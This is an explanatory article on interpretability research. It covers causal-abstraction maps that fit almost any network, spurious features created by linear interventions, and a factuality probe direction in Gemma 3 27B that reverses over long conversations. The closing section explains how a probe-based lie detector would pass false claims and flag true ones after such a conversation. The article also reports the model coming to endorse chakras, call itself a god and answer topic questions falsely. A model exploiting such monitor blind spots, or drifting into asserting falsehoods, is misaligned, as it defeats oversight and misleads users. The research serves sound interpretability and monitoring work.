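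A second task showed the same pattern. The original model correctly answered 36.3% of questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. Todd and colleagues trained it to sharpen the repeating number features that it uses for addition, and accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training. Copying only the sharpened features into the original model gave an accuracy of 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most recovered most of the gain.

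The copying experiment shows that blurred helices alone explain few of the errors, though researchers might have concluded from the first result that they were the cause. A shape can therefore be a useful training target and still be an incomplete account of the mechanism.

### Maps that fit almost any network

The interventions so far changed lines, planes or curves that researchers had found in the activations. Another method starts with an algorithm and searches for where the network might represent its variables. For two-digit addition, one variable might be whether the units carry a one. The units carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

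To find this variable, researchers train an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. They take some of these coordinates from the source input, here 18 + 11, keep the rest from the base input, 27 + 64, and convert back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_{\text{swap}}(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. In causal abstraction, the framework behind this method, a high match rate on new input pairs counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

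*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this evidence is worthless if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under the paper's assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it. The most important assumption is that different inputs always give different activations, which the paper shows is almost certain for a transformer with random weights. The activations then identify the input, so $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. For any two inputs that contribute to a swap, it can map the result to an activation that gives the required answer. The other assumptions mostly require enough available activations, for instance at least one in each layer for every possible output.

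Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The task was to predict the next word in texts such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the next word should be "Juana". The researchers tested how well a hypothetical algorithm that tracks the order of the names fitted Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a flexible nonlinear $\phi$, the algorithm perfectly fitted even models with random weights, which can't do the task. With $\phi$ restricted to rotations and reflections, only the fully trained 410-million-weight model gave a near-perfect fit, and the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task.

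This is a problem for anyone who studies curved representations. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps prevents the trick but assumes that networks store concepts linearly. Allowing nonlinear maps removes that assumption, but a successful map is then little evidence of how the network works.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), led by Thomas Icard, offers one reply. It accepts the theorem, and even accepts that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but it denies that they all explain the network. A good explanation predicts what happens with new inputs, and a lookup table does not. The mango experiment gives some support for this. The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new texts with familiar names, but mostly failed when the names had not appeared in the training texts. A test on new inputs is therefore stronger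 the more those inputs differ from the training texts.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest first fitting the curve to ordinary activations. Their curve passes through averages of activations recorded without intervention, and they did not adjust it to make the interventions succeed. This removes most of the freedom that the theorem relies on. But the method requires knowing which activations to average, which was easy for weekdays because the researchers knew the right answers and their order.

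Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained one to make Pythia-1B follow a rule that doesn't exist in English, with singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. It worked to a considerable extent, and two coordinates are enough to show how. Let $g$ be the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let $n$ be the grammatical number of the next verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". Both subjects are singular, so both have $n=-1$.

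| | $g$ | $n$ | $n-g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| The man, with $g$ from "the woman" and $n-g$ kept | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear map can use $g$ and $n-g$ as its new coordinates. Replacing the man's $g$ with the woman's while keeping his $n-g$ raises $n$ to 1, so the model predicts "are". The intervention has created a connection that the model itself never makes, between a direction that only distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output.

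The same thing happened with a hypothesis that, unlike this gender rule, is plausible. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found two dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B through which they could control the 1 carried in addition. When they deleted those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model didn't use the dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

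The researchers also describe a way to detect the problem. For a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, activations from ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their own output. For the spurious features, activations from ordinary inputs differed along one direction, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the output, so the swap moved activations to places where ordinary inputs never put them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which is harmless in some cases and misleading in others.

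By these standards, the evidence is stronger for the weekday circle and the character counts than for the carried 1. Researchers found the circle and the counts in ordinary activations before they intervened, and deleting the counts' representation also harmed the model's performance.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Even a direction that passes these tests may do so only in the kind of text the researchers used. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a direction for factuality through long conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both answers. They trained a logistic regression on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual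 answers from false ones. "Yes" was right as often as "No", so the regression couldn't succeed by recognising the word.

For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences across each set of questions. A question whose factual answer scores 3 and whose false answer scores −2 contributes 5. A negative total means that, overall, the direction ranks false answers as more factual.

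The researchers first tested the direction on a short exchange in which the user announces opposite day and the model gives a couple of wrong answers. The total turned negative, which suggested that the direction had always tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the facts. They then trained a new direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to favour the factual answer even when the instructions called for the false one.

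They then replayed a conversation in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new direction still classified general questions correctly, but its classifications reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?". The model's answers changed in much the same way.

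| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | Correct answers after the conversation on that topic |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra questions are the cleaner test. The results for the general questions were stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the direction classified such questions accurately after these same conversations, but the reversal appeared across most of the later layers.

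The direction changed about as much when the researchers replayed a script from elsewhere as when Gemma had produced the conversation itself. Fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the direction, and a story about a language model becoming conscious shifted it only somewhat. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker.

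This could mean that the direction represented factuality at the start and came to represent something else. Alternatively, the direction may have always tracked what the current speaker would assert as true, rather than factuality. The two coincide in short prompts because the speaker is a well-informed assistant. The opposite-day training rules out only a simple version of the second interpretation, in which the direction tracks the answer that an explicit instruction calls for.

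The second reading explains more of the results. A speaker who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, which would explain why general questions are unaffected. The second reading also explains the alternation in the argument and the weak effect of stories, which the model narrates without endorsing. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation, rather than a change in what the model believes.

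One experiment fits the first reading better. The researchers found another direction, at the token just before the answer, and added it to the activations. With no earlier conversation, this pushed the model towards answering "yes". After the conversation about chakras, the same vector pushed it towards "no", so the later layers processed it differently. The effect did not reverse in the conversation about consciousness. This direction also comes from a different position in the text than the first one, so the result doesn't establish what the first one represented.

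A direction that separated fact from falsehood in all these conversations would show that the model represents the facts somewhere else. Such a direction is worth looking for because Ying and colleagues found several truth directions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, some more general than others. Until someone finds one, researchers who describe a "factuality direction" have to specify the kinds of conversation it covers.

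Larger models may be more prone to such reversals. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight one. That could be because small models make less use of earlier text. Three sizes from one family can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect directions to be more stable in models with a trillion weights.

### Use in monitoring

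Some researchers hope to use probes as lie detectors that stop a conversation when the model represents its own statement as false. By the end of the conversation about chakras, a detector based on Gemma's factuality direction would have passed the false claims and flagged the true ones. Testing it on general knowledge would not have revealed this. A monitor can be useful without a full account of the mechanism, but it needs to be tested on long, strange conversations, where it matters most.
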